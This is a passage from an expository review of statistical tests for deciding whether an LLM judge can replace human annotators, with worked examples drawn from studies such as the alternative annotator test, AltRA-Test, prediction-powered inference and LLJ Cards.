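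With 100 items, an agreement rate of 68% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so an ordinary significance test will often find no significant difference between people and a clearly worse model. The fewer items researchers collect, the more often this happens. In a *non-inferiority test*, researchers instead start by assuming that the model is worse than people by at least a stated margin, and they accept the model only if the data rule this out.

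### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a test that compares the model with each human annotator in turn. It requires at least three people who label the same items. Researchers leave out one person and check, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees with more of the remaining annotators. They repeat this for each annotator.

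For each person left out, let d be the share of items on which the person fits the others better, minus the share on which the model does. Ties count as zero. The model "beats" the person if d is significantly below a margin ε, which allows for the model being cheaper. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item scores (1 if the person fits better, −1 if the model does, 0 for a tie). Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.

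In the following example, Anna, Ben and Cara each accept or reject 100 triples, and ε is 0.1. With three people and a yes-or-no question, the person left out fits better than the model only when all three people agree and the model disagrees with them. This happens on eight triples, whichever person is left out. The model fits better when it agrees with the other two people and the person left out does not.

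| Person left out | Model fits better | Person fits better | Tie | p-value | Cut-off | Beaten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 14 | 8 | 78 | 0.0005 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Ben | 10 | 8 | 82 | 0.003 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Cara | 4 | 8 | 88 | 0.043 | 0.027 | No |

The cut-offs are stricter than the usual 0.05 because three tests give the model three chances to win by luck. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of wins that are false. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the i-th a cut-off of (i/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). Without the correction, the model would also have beaten Cara, who fits the others better than the model does.

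The *winning rate* is the share of annotators the model beats, here two out of three. A model passes if its rate is at least one half, so this one can replace a human annotator. The result depends heavily on the margin ε and the sample size. The model would beat nobody if ε were zero, or if ε were 0.1 but there were only 50 triples and every count in the table were half as large.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. GPT-4o beat nine of ten crowd workers at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none of three experts at choosing the better of two chatbot conversations. Within the single task of judging photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. These models date from 2024,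 so the pass rates are old, but the variation between tasks is a good reason to test a model on the exact question it will answer.

The margin, ε, mattered just as much. The four models in this comparison passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one when it was below 0.05. Calderon and colleagues justify a larger margin for expert annotators by the experts' cost and reliability. But saving money is only a reason to accept a worse judge, not evidence that the judge is good, so readers need to see the result for several margins.

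Skewed labels are a more serious problem for generated knowledge. In one set of summaries that Calderon and colleagues used, 89% of the items had a majority score of 5 out of 5 for factual consistency. They point out that a model answering 5 every time would pass. Likewise, if 90% of triples are good and each of three people judges 90% of them correctly, a model that accepts everything will usually pass on 200 triples with an ε of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. The few rejected triples then count as much in total as the many accepted ones, so a model that accepts everything should fail.

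### Plausibility ratings in STRIVE

*STRIVE* applied a version of this test to plausibility. Its sentences came in sets of four that differed only in who performed the action. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina caught a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. Eight undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics each rated 120 sentences on a four-point scale. The average kappa was 0.529 across the 28 pairs of raters and 0.530 between GPT-5.1 and the eight raters. After resampling the data many times, *STRIVE* concluded with 95% confidence that the model's average was no more than 0.05 below the human one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only other model of the six to meet this standard.

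This is good evidence that GPT-5.1 rated these sentences much as the students did. But *STRIVE* compared average kappas and did not count how many annotators the model beat, and one careless rater can make a weak model look as good as the humans on average. Each of the eight raters belongs to a quarter of the human pairs but only an eighth of the pairs with the model, so a careless rater lowers the human average twice as much as the model's. For example, if seven raters agree with one another at 0.60 and everyone agrees with the eighth at 0.20, the human average is 0.50. A model that agrees with the seven at 0.54 and with the eighth at 0.20 would have almost the same average, although it is worse than seven of the eight people. Nothing suggests that this happened in *STRIVE*, but a winning rate would have ruled it out.

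The choice of statistic can also decide the result. The students also judged which pairs of characters would look alike in a photograph, and most pairs looked different. GPT-5.1 failed on this question by kappa (0.113, against 0.407 among people) but passed by Gwet's AC1 (0.774 against 0.747), which stays high when one answer is very common. *STRIVE* sensibly treats its visual ratings as unvalidated.

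### Swapping a model into a group

An *equivalence test* has the stricter aim of showing that a model is neither much worse nor much better than a person. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) calculated Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, then replaced each person in turn with a model and recalculated it. They repeated this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes only if the data rule out both a fall and a rise in alpha as large as the margin.

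The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but failed on political fact-checks (p = 0.155). The failure means only that the data could not rule out a difference between the model and people large enough to matter, and it does not show that they differed.

A model can also fail an equivalence test by being too accurate, since replacing a careless annotator with such a model raises agreement. The test suits researchers who want to reproduce the variety of human opinion, but not those who only want reliable labels.

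Both tests need the same people to label every item, which crowd studies of triples rarely arrange. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each compared only ten pairs of texts, which was too few to test the model against any individual annotator, so the winning rate was uninformative. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the same people to label every item. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and compares alpha before and after. The model passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha) in at least 95% of resamples.

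If human alpha is 0.40, the margin is 0.06. The model's agreement with people can be more than 0.06 below human alpha and still pass, because one of the three pairs in each mixed group is still a pair of people. It could be as low as about 0.31 before alpha for the whole group fell by 0.06.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, 35% of the model-dataset pairs passed. This rose to 47% when each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, although some of the increase may be luck, since a poor model gets more chances to pass. All the models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets.

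One dataset of small photographs also had established correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether more accurate models were more likely to pass the test. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is strong evidence for the method in cases where people are usually right, as they were on 94% of these photographs.

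A model's agreement with human annotators is weak evidence when the annotators hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass the test once human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In the CANDLE study, the ratings of how many people had heard of a custom had a kappa of only 0.13, so they would not qualify.

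### Texts that divide people

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) claim more broadly that recent models and attentive people are indistinguishable as coders of text. They took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text concerns taxes, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers and 13 models labelled the same texts using the same written instructions, known as a codebook.

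In the seven studies where the three human coders agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an average alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the coders' average was 0.28 and the models' averages were between 0.29 and 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues call these levels comparable, but that depends on the margin allowed. A model at 0.47 is 0.14 below the coders' average of 0.61, which would fail the 0.05 margin that *STRIVE* used. The human benchmark is also low, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge, because the coders had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases.

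Nakamura and colleagues then left out each coder in turn and split the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the more reliable studies, the models matched the left-out coder on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed but only 66% of the texts where they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or codebooks and not from errors peculiar to models.

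Interpreting this fall requires knowing how a person would have done. The three coders cannot show this for the ambiguous texts, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third must match exactly one of them. Human agreement on these texts is therefore necessarily 50%, and researchers would need a fourth coder to learn how a person would do.

As a simple example, suppose that 80% of the texts are easy and each coder gives the usual answer on them 97% of the time, while the other 20% are contested and each coder gives the more popular answer only 60% of the time. A fourth coder with the same habits would match the left-out coder on 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. Two coders would agree on 86% of texts overall, close to the real average of 87%. Differences in difficulty could therefore produce the entire fall, even if the models were as good as people.

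Like the crowd's votes on the ComVE sentences, the fall shows that some texts are harder than others, but not why. A question with one correct answer that many people get wrong would produce the same pattern as an ambiguous question. Nakamura and colleagues provide better evidence of ambiguity. For one study, they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules, and alpha among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with people more.

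### Resembling people and being right

These tests measure how closely a model matches the annotators, not whether it is correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that for labels such as yes and no, the ideal judge in their test always gives the majority's answer. Suppose a test used 100 popular myths, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls, and 80% of people believed each one. A model that repeated every myth would be expected to beat three typical annotators, even with no allowance for cost. A model that correctly rejected every myth would fail badly, because all three annotators would agree against it on about half of the items. Omar and colleagues accept that a bias shared by people and the model limits every test that relies on human labels.

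Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that models can sometimes do better than the available people at estimating what share of a group would give a certain answer, which no single member of the group knows. At least 50 women, 50 men and 50 non-binary people had rated each of 120 online comments as toxic or not. Other people and several models then estimated what percentage of each group would find each comment toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was closer to the real percentage than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group.

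Amin and colleagues explain this by splitting up the average squared error of the mean of k estimates:

error = bias² + cV + (1 − c)V/k

The bias is how far the estimates are off on average, V is their variance, and c is the correlation between different estimators' errors. Collecting more estimates shrinks only the last term. People's estimates vary a lot, so one person's estimate is unreliable. A model's estimates vary little, so a single one does well, but asking the model again barely helps because its bias remains.

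In the most striking result, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct answers from group members. This is a modest level of accuracy, because a yes or no carries little information about a percentage. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's answer has an average squared error of 0.21, and the mean of five answers has 0.042. A model that guessed 50% would miss the real figure by 20 percentage points and still match the five women, with a squared error of 0.04. The mean of 50 women's answers would have an error of only 0.0042, which the model could match only if it missed by less than seven points.

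The advantage also has limits, since a model's errors grew as the groups became more specific and were generally larger for less common groups. People were better than most models at judging how the views of men and non-binary people differed on each comment. Some models did worse when they reasoned at length, apparently because they began applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what the group would say. For generated knowledge, these results support using a model to estimate how many people in a large, well-documented population would accept a statement, but they offer much less support for asking it what people in one region of Egypt consider normal.

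Models may also apply a difficult codebook better than the people a project can afford to hire. In Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, 24 students labelled sentences from TED talks as expressing emotion, judging behaviour or evaluating things. The students had practised for a semester but did not reach high agreement. The models' labels matched a trained linguist's labels better than they matched the students'. However, that linguist's labels were the only standard, and the students were not native English speakers. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, crowd workers also agreed with the three coders less than the models did.

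Resembling human annotators is a reasonable goal for questions about what a population believes, but not for questions about what is true. For the latter, Calderon and colleagues describe a version of the test in which known correct answers replace the remaining annotators and the margin is zero. A few hundred triples checked against good evidence would therefore be more useful than thousands of crowd votes.

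### Correcting a model's labels with a small human sample

Researchers who want to know the overall share of acceptable triples do not need a model that can replace a person. They can use an imperfect judge on every triple and measure its errors on a random sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called *prediction-powered inference*. For an average, the formula is

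corrected estimate = average model label on all N items + average of (human label − model label) on the n sampled items

For instance, if a model accepts 92% of 10,000 triples, researchers might have people judge a random sample of 400 of them. If the model accepts 370 of these and the people accept 342, the model's count is too high by 28 triples, or seven percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 92% − 7%, or 85%. Because the sample is random, this estimate is right on average even if the model is often wrong.

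The model's quality determines how much precision the method adds. The variance of the corrected estimate is

(variance of the model's labels)/N + (variance of human label − model label)/n

Suppose that the model accepted 36 triples that people rejected and rejected 8 that people accepted. The 95% margin of error is then about 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 points from the 400 human labels alone. All 10,000 model labels therefore reduce the margin only as much as about 60 extra human labels would. If the model had instead accepted 30 triples that people rejected and rejected 2 that people accepted, the difference would still be 28, but the margin would be 2.7 points, and the model's labels would help as much as about 235 extra human ones.

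If the model and people disagree on more than about 13% of the triples in this example, the formula gives a wider margin than the human labels alone. A later version of the method lets researchers give the model's labels less weight, which avoids most of this loss. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time would add very little here.

The method corrects the model's estimate towards whatever the sampled labels measure. If the 400 labels come from workers who believe that red enrages bulls, the corrected figure will include their mistake, but if someone checked those triples against reliable evidence, the figure will estimate the share that are true. Studies that use both model and human judges, as Hu and colleagues did for GPT-5.1's knowledge base, could combine their labels this way wherever both judged the same random triples. This gives a better estimate for the whole collection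 but does not show which of the other 9,600 triples are bad.

### Items with more than one defensible answer

The correction assumes that each sampled triple has one right label, but some triples have more than one reading, like the statement about how many people can sleep in a small tent. If 70% of people take one reading and 30% the other, a model that always follows the popular reading is expected to pass a replacement test on such items, while one that always follows the other will fail. A careful person could defend either model's answers. Asking raters to mark every label they could defend, instead of only their favourite, would treat the two models equally.

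Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some items have no single right label. The lower end counts all ambiguous items as no, and the upper end counts them all as yes. If 780 of 1,000 triples are clearly acceptable, 100 are clearly not, and the other 120 are open to either answer, the acceptance rate lies between 78% and 90%. A single figure such as 84% would hide that the result depends on how one reads the other 120.

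To avoid reviewing every item, they use disagreement among several models to estimate how many items are ambiguous, then correct the estimate with a reviewed random sample, much as in prediction-powered inference. For example, suppose the models disagree on 9% of all triples. In a random sample of 200, they disagree on 18, but reviewers find 24 ambiguous. The corrected share is then 9% + (24 − 18)/200, or 12%. Model disagreement is a useful first sign of ambiguity because the models disagreed much more on texts that had divided the coders. The method will still miss any misconception that all the models share.

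Sometimes different groups of people give different answers. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that followed a smaller group's views rarely passed the test when a larger group dominated the annotator pool. They recommend running the test separately within each group when the model should represent both. For statements about customs, this would require at least three raters per item from every community concerned.

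### What to report about an LLM judge

Readers can only assess a replacement test if they know how the researchers chose the judge, the annotators and the margin. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the annotators' expertise and training, explain their choice of the margin ε, and report the agreement among the annotators, the winning rate and the scores of all the models they compared. Researchers can easily make a model look good by comparing it with deliberately weak annotators, and the agreement figure helps readers detect this.

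*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller standard, with 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context of the evaluation, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up of the judge and the evidence that it works. Some questions are about practical details that papers often omit, such as the model's exact version and the date the researchers used it.

The questions about the trial phase may be the most valuable for replacement tests. In answering them, researchers state which models and prompts they tried, whether they changed the criteria afterwards, and why they stopped. Without this information, a reader cannot tell a judge that passed on the first attempt from one that passed on the fifth. Researchers can reduce the problem further by choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the test on another.

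The cards set no pass marks, so a researcher could answer all 45 questions and still use a poor judge. They also have no question about whether the human labels were independent of the model. Researchers should add one, because labels from annotators who have seen a model's suggestions, as in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, can help that model pass almost any of these tests.
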